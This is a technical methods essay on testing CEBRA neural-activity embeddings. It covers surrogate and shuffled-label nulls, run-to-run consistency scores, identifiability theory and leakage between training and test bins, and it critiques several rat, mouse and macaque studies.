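Noise in spike counts can spoil the first two recipes. Steps taken from raw counts consist mostly of counting noise, which cancels out in the recording but accumulates in a sum of independent steps, so the simulated walk becomes far too large. In a noisy random walk, the variance of the difference between samples $k$ bins apart grows linearly with $k$, and the slope gives the true step variance. Noise also makes the correlation between adjacent bins underestimate $\varphi$. The correlation at two bins divided by the correlation at one bin is a better estimate, since noise lowers both by the same factor.

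An autoregressive model fit to all channels together predicts each channel from the past of every channel, and the resulting simulation can rotate. When it does, it is of little use as a null for the claim that neural activity rotates. It is the right null for the claim that a rotation follows the animal's movements, because the simulated rotations are unrelated to movement.

Phase randomisation preserves the correlations between channels, including those with a time lag, if it adds the same random phase to every channel at a given frequency. Using separate random phases for each channel destroys these correlations, and real data could then outperform the surrogates just because neurons fire together.

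If a rat runs laps at a steady pace, its neural activity has a peak at the lap frequency, and phase randomisation preserves the peak. Surrogates with common phases may therefore contain loops, and comparing the recording with them tests whether its ring is more than a rhythm shared by the neurons with different delays. Phase randomisation also treats the recording as if its end joined its beginning, so any mismatch between the two adds spurious fast components. The surrogate of a spike train also contains fractional and negative values. Replacing each value with the real count of the same rank restores the counts but slightly changes the frequencies.

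*The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* claims that the largest component of motor cortex activity is nearly the same whatever movement the monkey makes. As a control, it used random surrogate responses matched to each neuron's frequency content. The analysis used demixed PCA, a variant of PCA that separates the effects of task variables. Across 1,000 surrogates for each of six datasets, no component had more than 18% of its variance shared across conditions, compared with as much as 98% in the real data. Smoothness can't explain a difference that large. But the surrogates were essentially filtered noise and didn't resemble real responses, so the paper also used more realistic ones, in one case made by first removing the shared component from each real neuron's response.

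### Matching several covariances at once

Ordinary shuffles cannot preserve both smoothness and the correlations between neurons. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why this is a problem when testing whether a neural representation stays stable over time. Shuffling time points preserves the number of dimensions that the population uses but destroys smoothness, and shuffling task conditions does the reverse. Both properties can make a representation look stable, because one-dimensional activity can vary along only one direction and very smooth activity barely changes within a trial.

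The usual solution is tensor maximum entropy (TME), which measures the data's covariance along each of three dimensions (time, neuron and condition) and draws surrogates from the most random distribution with those covariances. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used such surrogates to set a lower bound on how well the activity of different animals can be aligned, and randomly chosen windows of real activity to set a second lower bound.

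TME needs trials with a common time axis, which suits reaching movements and repeated films. Recordings of a freely moving animal have no such axis. Stretching every lap of the rat to the same duration would create one, but position along the track would largely determine it, so the surrogates would keep the relation to position that the test is supposed to exclude.

The number of channels also affects whether a result is significant against surrogates. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied jPCA to 1,000 TME surrogates to test whether rotations were a by-product of tuning and smoothness. Rotations were significant in the full neural population, but not when the researchers reduced it to match the number of muscle or movement signals. The neurons' dynamics had presumably not changed, so the test had lost power. A contrastive embedding of a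 dozen neurons may likewise fail to beat its surrogates because the test lacks power.

All of these studies used PCA or related methods, so their percentages cannot serve as thresholds for CEBRA. The surrogates can be reused, with a new encoder trained on each. Goodness of fit is not always the best statistic for comparing real and surrogate data, because surrogates that preserve the autocorrelation also preserve most of what time-only training can learn from a nearly Gaussian recording. To test whether the embedding reflects behaviour, the statistic should be something like the accuracy of decoding position on held-out laps. The surrogate embeddings keep the original position labels. Because the embeddings and the labels are both smooth, some surrogate embeddings will match the labels by chance, and the real embedding has to match the labels better than they do.

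### A synthetic recording with a known answer

Tests on null data can show that a method finds structure where there is none, but a method that never finds any structure would pass them all. A positive control tests whether the method recovers a known structure from synthetic data.

Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on synthetic data with 100 simulated neurons and 15,000 samples. For each sample they drew a label $c$ at random between 0 and $2\pi$, then a two-dimensional latent point from a Gaussian centred on $(c,\,2\sin c)$, so that the points scatter around one period of a sine wave. A randomly initialised invertible network converted each point into 100 firing rates, and Poisson noise turned the rates into spike counts. The score was the R² of a linear regression between the embedding and the true latent points. Over 100 runs, label-supervised CEBRA scored significantly higher than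 the visualisation methods t-SNE and UMAP, and than pi-VAE, a generative model that also uses labels. Schneider and colleagues also generated versions with other types of noise, including one in which neurons could not fire again for 10 ms after a spike.

Given the published variances, the curve $(c,\,2\sin c)$ accounts for about 90% of the variance of the latent points, and only the scatter around it is information that the encoder could not get from the label. An encoder that reproduced the curve and ignored the scatter would have an R² of about 0.90. The benchmark is good evidence that CEBRA can undo a complicated mixing of signals when it has the right label. Comparing its score with 0.90 would help show whether it recovers more than the label provides, but measuring how well it recovers the scatter alone would be a better test.

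The samples in this dataset are independent and their order is arbitrary, so it does not test time-only training. With the one-bin encoder that Schneider and colleagues used, time-only training on these data should score zero on fresh pairs, even though the neurons encode the latent points well. The dataset is therefore a convenient check for memorisation. It also illustrates that a time-only encoder can miss a strong neural code that has no continuity in time.

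A small change would turn it into a positive control for time-only training. The label would move around the circle in small random steps, and the latent points would be centred on $(\cos c,\,\sin c)$ so that the curve has no break where $c$ returns to zero. Adding a few channels with slow drift unrelated to the label would make the test more realistic. The researcher sets the speeds of the label and the drift, so the earlier formula roughly predicts which should dominate. If the embedding shows the circle when the drift is faster than the label but not when it is slower, the researcher knows how much electrode drift a real recording can contain before a time-only embedding stops reflecting the neural code.

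## Consistency across training runs and animals

A ring that appears in a single training run could be an accident of the encoder's random starting weights, so researchers often repeat the training and check whether the embeddings agree. Good agreement rules out such an accident, but it is much weaker evidence about where the ring comes from, because the runs also share labels, signal smoothness and preprocessing, any of which can make them agree.

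### How to compute the score

The consistency score is the R² of a linear map from one embedding to another. Two runs on the same recording need no alignment, since row $t$ of each embedding comes from the same time bin. A linear regression predicts the point $b_t$ in one embedding from the point $a_t$ in the other, and the score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t\lVert b_t-(Wa_t+c)\rVert^2}{\sum_t\lVert b_t-\bar b\rVert^2},$$

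where $W$ and $c$ are the fitted matrix and intercept and $\bar b$ is the mean of the $b_t$. The map is necessary because rotating all the points together leaves the loss unchanged, so each run ends up with its own orientation.

The score depends on the direction of the regression. A ring predicts its projection onto a line perfectly, but the line predicts only half of the ring's variance. Schneider and colleagues fit the regression in both directions for each pair of runs, so ten runs give 90 scores.

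Two rats have different neurons and run at different times, so their samples need aligning before the regression. Schneider and colleagues divided the track into 100 bins for each running direction, averaged each rat's embedding points within each bin and rescaled each average to length one. This gives 200 matched points per rat. In label-supervised training, the label is therefore used twice, first to select positives and then to decide which points to compare.

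The expected R² between unrelated embeddings is above zero. With $d$ source dimensions and $n$ independent points, it is $d/(n-1)$, or 1.5% for three dimensions and 200 bins. For the 32-dimensional embeddings that Schneider and colleagues also compared, it would be 16%. An example in the CEBRA documentation aligns two sets of random numbers, with five and eight dimensions, by random labels in 100 bins and then scores them. The score should be about 5% when the five-dimensional set is the source and 8% when the eight-dimensional set is. Smoothness raises the baseline further. If 200 bin averages vary so slowly that they amount to 20 independent points, the expected R² for three dimensions is 16%.

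### Four rats and ten runs

Schneider and colleagues trained each method ten times on data from each of the four rats. CEBRA was more consistent and less variable across runs than the other methods. Across rats, label-supervised CEBRA was significantly more consistent than every alternative, according to the supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*.

The advantage of time-only CEBRA was less clear. It differed significantly from UMAP and from pi-VAE without labels, but not from t-SNE (p = 0.48), autoLFADS, a generative model of spike trains (p = 0.11), or pi-VAE with labels (p = 0.9988). Label-supervised CEBRA beat time-only CEBRA (p = 0.011). CEBRA's advantage was therefore clearest when it was trained on the label used for alignment. Labels alone don't guarantee agreement, since pi-VAE with labels did no better than time-only CEBRA.

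Schneider and colleagues picked the training settings that gave the highest average run consistency. They tuned the competitors in a similar way, trying 100 settings for UMAP and starting t-SNE from principal components to make its runs agree. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a comparison with shuffled data would need the same search on every shuffle. In the preprint, they also varied the temperature from 0.1 to 3.21, and judging by the caption, 3.21 seems to be the most consistent value for the first rat. Goodness of fit on a three-dimensional sphere cannot exceed 0.43 bits at that temperature, so the most reproducible setting need not be the one that captures the most information.

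Training one model on all the animals together made their embeddings agree more (p = 0.024 for the rats and p = 0.00006 for mice watching a film). This is expected, because joint training draws positives from all the animals, so the loss rewards agreement between them.

The p-value for the rats is also too low. The reported t of 2.22 gives p = 0.024 only with 11 degrees of freedom, which treats the 12 ordered pairs of rats as independent. If the two directions of each pair carried the same information, t would drop to 1.50 and p would rise to about 0.10. The mouse result would still be significant after the same correction, with p at about 0.006. Even then, the six remaining pairs would not be independent, because they are drawn from only four animals.

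### Why equally good encoders should agree

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the theorem behind the score. It covers models that pick the right candidate $y$ for a reference $x$ with probability

$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f$ encodes the reference and $g$ the candidates. Suppose that a second model, with encoders $f^*$ and $g^*$, gives exactly the same probabilities. For any two candidates $y_A$ and $y_B$, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both models. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

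$$\bigl(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\bigr)\cdot f(x)=\bigl(g^*(y_A)-g^*(y_B)\bigr)\cdot f^*(x).$$

Each pair of candidates gives one such equation. For a $d$-dimensional embedding, choose $d$ pairs whose difference vectors point in $d$ independent directions, and write the vectors as the columns of matrices $G$ and $G^*$. Then $G^\top f(x)=G^{*\top}f^*(x)$, and inverting $G^\top$ gives

$$f(x)=A\,f^*(x),\qquad A=(G^\top)^{-1}G^{*\top}.$$

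The matrix $A$ does not depend on $x$, so one linear map relates the two embeddings everywhere. The proof requires the candidates to vary enough to supply the $d$ independent directions, so a classifier with a three-dimensional embedding needs at least four classes.

CEBRA fits this form, with $g$ equal to $f$ divided by the temperature. Its usual setup allows a stronger conclusion because it uses a single encoder for both samples. The ideal similarity score is fixed apart from a term that depends only on the reference. With a single encoder, the score is symmetric and each point's similarity to itself is always $1/\tau$, so that term must also be the same for any two ideal encoders at the same temperature. All the angles between points then match, and the two embeddings can differ only by a rotation or a reflection. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*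 (2026), which studies how far retrained models agree up to simple transformations, cites a similar result for the InfoNCE loss under certain conditions.

The consistency score is more lenient than this. A linear map with an intercept can match a tiny ring near one pole of the sphere to a ring around the equator with an R² of 1, even though the first embedding has nearly collapsed and fits the data much worse. Allowing only rotations and reflections would reveal the difference.

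The CEBRA user guide recommends comparing runs on the same dataset to confirm that the model is set up properly. The theorem supports this check because disagreement between runs suggests that training stopped before reaching the ideal solution, or that the network or the sphere cannot represent it.

### Agreement without a shared code

Schneider and colleagues note in the supplement that consistency is "mostly independent from the data generating process". It requires data that vary enough and an encoder that preserves that variation. Recovering the true latent variables requires further assumptions, similar to those needed for label-supervised training to recover the label. In time-only training, for example, the latents must cover their space evenly, and this assumption fails when a rat lingers at the water spouts.

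The supplement also extends the theorem to recordings in which the same latents produce different activity, as in two animals with different neurons. Only the distribution of the latents has to match across recordings. In label-supervised training, the label takes the place of the latent, and rats on the same track have similar distributions of position. Embeddings from different rats should therefore agree closely whenever each rat's activity reveals its position, even if it does so differently in each rat.

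Suppose two animals run on a circular track. In the first, each neuron fires around one place, so neighbouring places have similar activity. In the second, each of 200 places has its own random pattern across the neurons, and the patterns for neighbouring places are no more alike than those for opposite ones, so the raw activity contains no ring. Each animal has its own encoder, trained on position with positives drawn from nearby places. A flexible enough encoder will memorise the second animal's pattern for each place, and both recordings will map to the same circle, $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, up to a rotation.

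If each encoder makes independent, normally distributed errors in the angle, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, then matching single samples by position gives

$$R^2=e^{-2\sigma^2}.$$

Errors of 10° give an R² of 0.94, while errors of 45° give 0.29. In the 45° case, averaging 50 samples in each position bin reduces the error of the average to about 6.6° and raises the R² to 0.97. Averaging by label removes most of the variation that the label does not explain, including most of the differences between the two animals.

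In this example the lookup table also works on new laps, so held-out scoring would not reveal the difference between the codes. On training samples, an encoder that has memorised the labels will also reproduce the circle, even if the activity contains no information about position.

### Near-equal loss and different maps

The theorem assumes identical probabilities, which real training never achieves. Roeder and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to this limit using canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two embeddings and 0 when they are uncorrelated. For contrastive models of small photographs, the correlation rose with longer training, more data and wider networks (from 64 to 8,192 units).

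Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models with nearly equal output distributions need not have similar representations. In their construction, the samples of each class cluster around the direction of that class's vector. Lengthening the class vectors concentrates each sample's probability on its own class. The other classes then have so little probability that rearranging the clusters barely changes the model's output distribution. As the vectors grew from length 3 to 18, the divergence between two such models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while their mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

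They also found a milder case in practice. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions also differed considerably. The pair shows that similar losses don't guarantee similar embeddings or predictions, but it isn't an example of different embeddings with nearly identical predictions.

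Nielsen and colleagues found that a stricter distance between models, based on the variance of differences in log-probability, limits how different their embeddings can be. For models at distance $\epsilon$ with $M$-dimensional embeddings, the dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 1 means unrelated. With three dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/6, so it was uninformative for the two classifiers, which were 1.55 apart. In synthetic tests, widening the networks from 16 to 256 units reduced the distance between them and made their embeddings more similar.

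The CEBRA user guide suggests using more hidden units and output dimensions when runs disagree. But a wider encoder can also memorise more, so any improvement in agreement on training samples may be due to memorisation.

CEBRA's embedding vectors have length one, so the temperature sets the scale of their similarities, as vector length otherwise would. At a low temperature, such as the minimum of 0.1 in the EEG study, the loss depends mainly on the closest negatives, and rearranging distant clusters has little effect on it.

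### Finer labels in the EEG study

In *Dyadic Neural Dynamics*, Glushanina and colleagues trained five encoders on each set of labels. Finer labels gave a better fit but less agreement across runs. The researchers conclude that the most generalisable findings are based on broad distinctions, such as that between speaker and listener.

Geometry alone could produce this pattern. The ideal score for discrete labels is the same for every pair of different labels, so the clusters should be equally far apart. In three dimensions, at most four clusters can be equally spaced. With more labels, training can only approximate equal spacing, and swapping two labels' positions may barely change the loss.

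Suppose that each run forms $K$ tight clusters of equal size, spread through all three dimensions, and assigns the labels to them at random. The expected consistency score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{3}{K-1}\qquad(K\ge4).$$

| Labels | Expected score with random placement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.20 |

Two embeddings that each form two tight clusters always agree, because a linear map with an intercept can send any two distinct points to any other two. In three dimensions, it can do the same with four points that don't lie in one plane. High agreement for the two-label set therefore doesn't show that speaker and listener roles generalise better. The sixteen-label runs would be informative if they scored well above 0.20, because that would mean something in the recordings keeps certain clusters together. The study doesn't report consistency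 scores for its shuffled controls.

### Null controls for agreement

A refit null for consistency should score agreement on held-out samples, with the linear map fitted to one part of the held-out data and tested on another. Three versions separate the main sources of agreement:

| Null | What the embeddings have in common |
|---|---|
| Several random starts on one shuffled dataset | Activity, false labels and pipeline |
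| One start on each of several different shuffles | Activity and pipeline |
| Several animals, each with its own shuffle | Pipeline and the general form of the task |

If runs on one shuffled dataset agree on training samples but not on held-out ones, they have memorised the same false labels. Agreement that persists on held-out samples must come from something else, such as a strong drift or a few dominant components that almost any encoder would preserve. Comparing untrained encoders would help identify the source. If most of the variance in a recording lies in three components, two random networks may agree well because each roughly applies a linear map to the same three signals. If the runs disagree on both training and held-out samples, the pipeline and the neural activity alone can't explain a high consistency score with the true labels.

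Encoders trained on different shuffles share no false labels, so any agreement between them beyond the chance baseline must come from the neural activity or its processing. If they agree as well as encoders trained on the same shuffle, the labels contribute nothing to the agreement. If encoders trained on the same shuffle agree better, but only on training samples, the difference measures memorisation of the shuffled labels.

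The comparison between animals should use the shuffled labels for alignment as well as training, because the real analysis uses the same labels for both. A null score that is high only on training samples again indicates memorisation. If it is also high on held-out laps, averaging smooth signals in position bins may be enough to create agreement. A low null score on held-out laps, alongside a high real one, would show that the real agreement depends on a link between position and activity in the animals. Aligning the same null embeddings by true position instead measures how much of the position code survives in an encoder that never learned it.

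The 90 scores from ten runs on one shuffled dataset count as a single null value. At ten runs per dataset, the usual minimum of 19 null datasets requires training 190 encoders for one animal and 760 for four.

The two animals on the circular track would pass all these tests, because position is readable from both. Testing whether their codes have the same geometry requires a comparison in which the labels stay the same and the neurons differ. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* includes one such comparison in the mouse visual cortex. Schneider and colleagues trained encoders on separate sets of 400 neurons, using the same film features as labels. Embeddings of two sets from the primary visual cortex agreed better than embeddings of one set from the primary visual cortex and one from another visual area (p = 0.0002). The film, the labels and the pipeline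 were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. However, the areas may differ in how clearly they encode the film, and a noisier embedding also lowers R².

The preprint repeats the comparison within each recording method. With label-supervised training, the t statistics were 1.52 for calcium imaging and 2.83 for Neuropixels, compared with 4.26 and 15.51 for time-only training. A t statistic also depends on the number of scores, so it doesn't directly measure the size of the difference. But the lower t statistics with label supervision are what one would expect if shared labels make different brain areas look more alike.

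## Held-out decoding in freely moving macaques

The memorisation that makes encoders agree on shuffled labels can also produce a low loss, tidy clusters and excellent decoding on the training samples. Held-out decoding guards against this only if the test samples differ enough from the training samples. In a recording sampled every half second or less, a test sample may be almost identical to a neighbouring training sample.

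A 2026 study of macaques moving around a large arena largely avoids this problem by holding out whole stretches of several minutes. Its encoders recovered the animals' height with 54–78% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance. Principal component analysis did about as well. The study did not retrain any encoder on shuffled labels. Two mouse studies with different designs show why both the split and retraining on shuffled labels matter.

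### How much a network can memorise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing every label with a random one. A small version of the Inception network still learned 100% of the random training labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, which is chance level, compared with 85.75% for the same network trained on the true labels. On the much larger ImageNet, a network learned 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories. The researchers did not adjust the training settings for the random labels.

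They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels to $n$ samples with $d$ inputs each. The macaque study has at most 7,200 half-second bins per session, and its encoder reads ten bins at a time. In a session with 443 units, each window contains 4,430 numbers, so the network in the theorem would need fewer than 19,000 weights. At CEBRA's default width, the encoder has about 38,000. The theorem doesn't cover CEBRA's architecture, but memorisation is a realistic possibility. Training also gives the encoder many chances to memorise, because with 5,000 steps and a batch size of 512, each training bin serves as a reference more than 400 times.

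*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels agree on the training examples but differ substantially on unseen inputs. A consistency null on held-out samples would detect this pattern in shuffled runs.

An encoder refitted on shuffled labels may still decode the true labels above chance. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on random labels still learned useful features if the images were randomly altered during training. Only the last layers fitted the random labels. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) investigates the related hypothesis that some layers of a network trained on shuffled labels retain much more information about the true labels than its outputs suggest. CEBRA's embedding is the output of the last layer, where this effect should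 be weakest, but there is no reason to expect decoding at exactly chance. For a p-value, the null run should be scored against its own shuffled labels.

### Neighbours on both sides of the split

When 80% of the time bins go to training at random, both neighbours of a test bin are also in the test set with probability $0.2^2=0.04$, so 96% of test bins have at least one neighbour in the training set. With a 70/30 split, 91% do.

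A decoder can exploit this without learning anything about behaviour. If an animal switches between ten equally common actions, each lasting three bins, a decoder that copies the label of the training bin closest in time, breaking ties at random, is right about 65% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The decoder needs only a signal that makes neighbouring moments look alike, such as slow drift.

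The encoder's receptive field can supply that signal even if the activity is pure noise, because neighbouring ten-bin windows share nine bins. Each bin in a test window also appears in nine other windows, and it is absent from the training data only if all nine are in the test set too, which has a probability of about one in two million. A random split of the embedding points therefore holds out labels but almost no neural activity.

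Splitting the recording into long contiguous pieces confines the overlap to the boundaries between them.

### Five stretches of time and a short gap

*Mid-superior temporal sulcus encodes spatial context and behavioral state* (Parodi, Lamacchia and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from a part of the temporal lobe that researchers had mostly studied in restrained monkeys, for its role in perceiving other individuals. Two macaques each explored a hexagonal arena alone while thirty cameras tracked their bodies. The arena was 2.4 m tall, with benches at about 1.5 m and a grated ceiling they could hang from. Five sessions of 30 to 60 minutes yielded 1,404 units (single neurons, or groups of neurons whose spikes could not be told apart).

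The researchers divided each session into five contiguous folds. They tested on one fold at a time, excluded 2 seconds of data on either side of it and trained a new encoder on the rest. A decoder then used the five nearest neighbours of each test point in the eight-dimensional embedding to predict either the animal's height (floor, bench or ceiling) or its current "syllable". The syllables were about ten recurring actions that the researchers had found by clustering body movements.

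The 2-second gap is shorter than the encoder's window, which spans ten 500 ms bins, or 5 seconds. If the researchers embedded the whole session in one pass, the first test window after a gap shares five bins with the last training window, and the next four share progressively fewer. The overlap affects five test bins on each side of each boundary, or 40 in a session of 3,600 to 7,200 bins. A longer gap would be better, but about 1% of the test bins can't account for the scores.

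The gap would have mattered more with shorter folds. Parodi and colleagues alternated between folds every 30 seconds for their regression models of single units. With a ten-bin encoder, ten of the 60 bins in each 30-second block would share activity with the training data.

Lengthening the folds also has a drawback. For models that predict neural activity, *BrainWideBench* found that test scores fell steadily as the blocks grew longer. Longer blocks leak less, but they put more time between training and test data, during which the probe can shift and neurons can drop out of the recording. Some of the drop in score with blocked folds therefore comes from a failure to generalise over time, as well as from the removal of leakage.

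Contiguous folds also leave some slow drift that a decoder can use. In the macaque study, the three middle folds have training data before and after them, so a decoder can interpolate. For decoding behaviour, *BrainWideBench* trains on the first 40% of a session's trials, tunes on the next 20% and tests on the last 40%, with 20-second gaps. The decoder then has to extrapolate, which is harder.

### No better than principal components

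Parodi and colleagues compared CEBRA with two simpler methods. One applied the same kind of nearest-neighbour decoder to the first eight principal components. The other applied logistic regression, a linear classifier, directly to the firing rates. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each class so that always guessing the most common class gives no advantage. The ranges cover the five sessions.

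| Variable | Chance | CEBRA | PCA | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 33% | 54–78% | 56–86% | 46–72% |
| Syllable | 9–14% | 17–27% | 16–28% | 15–26% |

An embedding is computed from the activity, so it can make information about height easier for a decoder to use, but it can't add any. CEBRA did not make that information easier to use here, despite having two advantages over PCA. It was trained on behavioural labels, and its encoder used 5 seconds of activity for each point, while the logistic regression, and apparently PCA, used single half-second bins.

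Firing rates score lower than PCA on height, but the two tests use different decoders as well as different inputs. A linear classifier with hundreds of inputs and a few thousand samples can easily overfit, so a nearest-neighbour decoder on the raw rates, or logistic regression on the eight components, would help explain the difference.

Parodi and colleagues conclude that their result doesn't depend on a particular nonlinear method. This is reasonable and strengthens the claim that the activity carries information about height. It also means that the decoding scores don't support any claim specific to the CEBRA embedding, such as one about the shape of its clusters.

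*BrainWideBench* makes a similar comparison on a larger scale, using 29 sessions from 13 mice performing a visual task. It fits the CEBRA encoder only on the training part of each session, freezes it, and trains a small neural network to decode the embedding. It compares this with a linear model and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple neural network), both applied directly to spike counts. Scores for movements are the share of variance explained, except for licking, where they are the share of deviance explained. All other scores are balanced accuracies.

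| Target | Linear | MLP | CEBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licking | 0.151 | 0.348 | 0.327 |
| Whisker motion | 0.175 | 0.268 | 0.280 |
| Wheel speed | 0.219 | 0.329 | 0.200 |
| Right paw speed | 0.091 | 0.157 | 0.164 |
| Left paw speed | 0.084 | 0.135 | 0.121 |
| Reward (chance 50%) | 81.3% | 87.7% | 78.0% |
| Choice (chance 50%) | 61.4% | 63.6% | 52.1% |
| Stimulus contrast (chance 20%) | 21.9% | 22.4% | 19.8% |

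The MLP beats CEBRA on six of the eight targets, and even the linear model beats it on four. For choice and contrast, CEBRA is close to chance, although the spike counts contain some information about them. According to the benchmark paper, training CEBRA on behaviour alone often hurt performance on the last three targets, which have one value per trial. CEBRA may have memorised the training trials, since an average session has only about 270. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the width of the time bins could also be tuned for the other two models.

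### A label left out of training

For claims about height, Parodi and colleagues trained a separate set of encoders, called Spatial-lite, on horizontal position, speed and how fast the head turned. They left out vertical position to avoid circularity. Height still varied smoothly in the resulting embedding.

Leaving height out of training removes its direct influence but not the influence of anything correlated with it. The benches stand in particular places, so an animal's horizontal position partly predicts its height, and its speed may too. An encoder that recovered only horizontal position could then decode height above chance. Predicting height from the four training labels alone would measure how much this matters. PCA uses no labels and also decodes height, so the information can't come from CEBRA's training, but the neurons could still represent horizontal position and predict height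 only through it.

In a related check, the researchers removed the variance in firing rates that gaze direction, other visual measures, body and head movement, and slow drift could explain. They could still decode height with 38–57% accuracy. They did not remove the variance explained by horizontal position, so the check does not rule out that explanation.

The separation is weaker for syllables. Parodi and colleagues decoded these from a second set of encoders, whose training labels included vertical position. They point out that the encoders were never trained on syllable labels, but the clustering that defined the syllables gave extra weight to the height and speed of 13 joints, so syllables are partly defined by two of the variables used in training. PCA decodes syllables equally well, so this overlap probably did not inflate the scores, but it could easily explain why syllables occupy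 different regions in the plotted embedding.

The researchers also examined whether the same syllable occupies different regions at different heights. They divided the distance between the average points for each height by the spread within a height. The ratios ranged from 1.33 to 3.73 across sessions. To test these ratios, they shuffled the height labels among the bins of each syllable 500 times.

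That shuffle breaks up visits, since a macaque on the ceiling usually stays there for several bins. Its visits may also cluster in one part of the session, in which case slow drift would separate ceiling bins from floor bins in the embedding. Bins with shuffled heights would come from all parts of the session and show no separation. Shuffling the heights of whole visits would be fairer. The encoder's training on horizontal position could also push the heights apart. In PCA space, the two sessions from the second animal had ratios of 1.42 and 1.82, so some of the separation exists without label training.

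The reported p-values are below 0.001, but 500 shuffles cannot give less than 1/501, or about 0.002, in any one session.

### Seeing past the transition

Wide windows create a separate problem when the timing of activity matters. Parodi and colleagues report that the embedded activity began moving towards the next syllable's region before the animal changed its behaviour, and they suggest that this part of the brain has access to information about upcoming actions.

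CEBRA's ten-bin encoder uses a centred window, so each point depends on the current bin, the five before it and the four after it. With 500 ms bins, a point from 2 seconds before a transition includes activity from the first half second after the transition, and later points include more. The embedding would drift towards the next syllable even if the neurons responded only once the new behaviour had begun.

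The control for this analysis circularly shifted the data 500 times. This preserves smoothness but does not control for the encoder's window, which includes later bins. The real embedding therefore always mixes in activity from after the transitions, whereas the shifted data have no consistent relation to them. An encoder that reads only the current and earlier bins would solve the problem.

Classifiers trained on the raw firing rates at single time points around the transitions, without CEBRA, were most accurate before the transition. This is independent evidence for anticipation, although the syllable boundaries are a little blurred because the clustering used movement frequencies as low as 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every 2 seconds.

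### Permuting labels after training

In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, Fermani, Chang and colleagues (2025) imaged neurons in the central amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, while mice ate or drank. They trained CEBRA in hybrid mode, with a five-bin encoder, on labels that marked when the animal was consuming. A random forest then predicted consumption from the embedding with 85–90% accuracy, compared with 60–75% for shuffled data. In sessions with water, sweet saccharin and bitter quinine, accuracy was 97–100%, compared with 71–73% for shuffled data.

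The researchers split the samples 70/30 in random order, so 91% of the test samples have an immediate neighbour in the training set and share four of five input bins with it. Their methods describe this split only for the random forest, so the encoder had apparently already been trained on the test samples and their labels.

They also report the forest's out-of-bag error, which is measured on each training sample using only the trees that did not train on it. This guards against some kinds of overfitting but not against leakage between neighbours, because each tree trains on its own random selection of samples, and for about 69% of the samples it leaves out, that selection includes an immediate neighbour.

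For the shuffled comparison, Fermani and colleagues permuted the data 1,000 times and scored each permutation with the forest they had already trained. The invented accuracies below illustrate what this procedure can miss when two equally common labels have no relation to the activity and the network is flexible enough to memorise them. They are about what one would expect if the samples were independent.

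| Case | True labels | Permuted after training | Encoder and decoder refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label, scored on training samples | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Unrelated label, scored on held-out samples | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Related label, scored on held-out samples | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, the real score is higher than all 1,000 permuted scores, giving a p-value of about 0.001, even though the label is meaningless. The permutations test whether the finished embedding matches the labels, which training already ensured. If the embedding is refitted to each permuted set of labels, it can memorise those labels too, and the apparent effect disappears.

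The remaining rows show that refitting isn't always necessary. If the test samples are independent of everything used in training, permuting only their labels is a valid test of whether the predictions carry information, and it takes much less compute than refitting.

The permuted scores of 60–75% are also a low bar. Suppose a mouse consumes during a fraction $\pi$ of the samples and the classifier predicts consumption equally often. If predictions and labels are unrelated, the expected accuracy is

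$$\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2 .$$

The formula gives 60% when $\pi$ is 0.28 and 75% when it is 0.15. Always answering "not consuming" would score 72% and 85%, much closer to the reported 85–90%. In the taste sessions, the mice received each liquid during two one-minute periods out of ten minutes. With $\pi=0.2$, the formula gives 68%, near the reported 71–73%, and the constant answer would score 80%. The forest's 97–100% is well above both, so the base rate does not explain it, but leakage and memorisation could.

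Fermani and colleagues also tracked the same neurons across recordings and used embeddings from drinking sessions to predict feeding, and vice versa. Accuracy was again higher than for shuffled data. Testing on a separate recording avoids having neighbouring samples in the training and test sets. The result would be much stronger if neither the encoder nor the decoder had used labels from the test session, but the researchers do not specify this in their methods. Their main conclusions depend less on CEBRA, because they also activated these neurons with light and measured how much the mice ate and drank.

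### Fitting models to shuffled labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, fit models to shuffled labels. They measured the activity of two groups of hypothalamic neurons as hungry mice approached food, and used CEBRA as a supplementary check on whether the groups' activity changed differently over time. The label rises from 0 at the start of each 30-second trial to 5 at the end, reaching 1 when the food becomes accessible and 4 when the mouse touches it.

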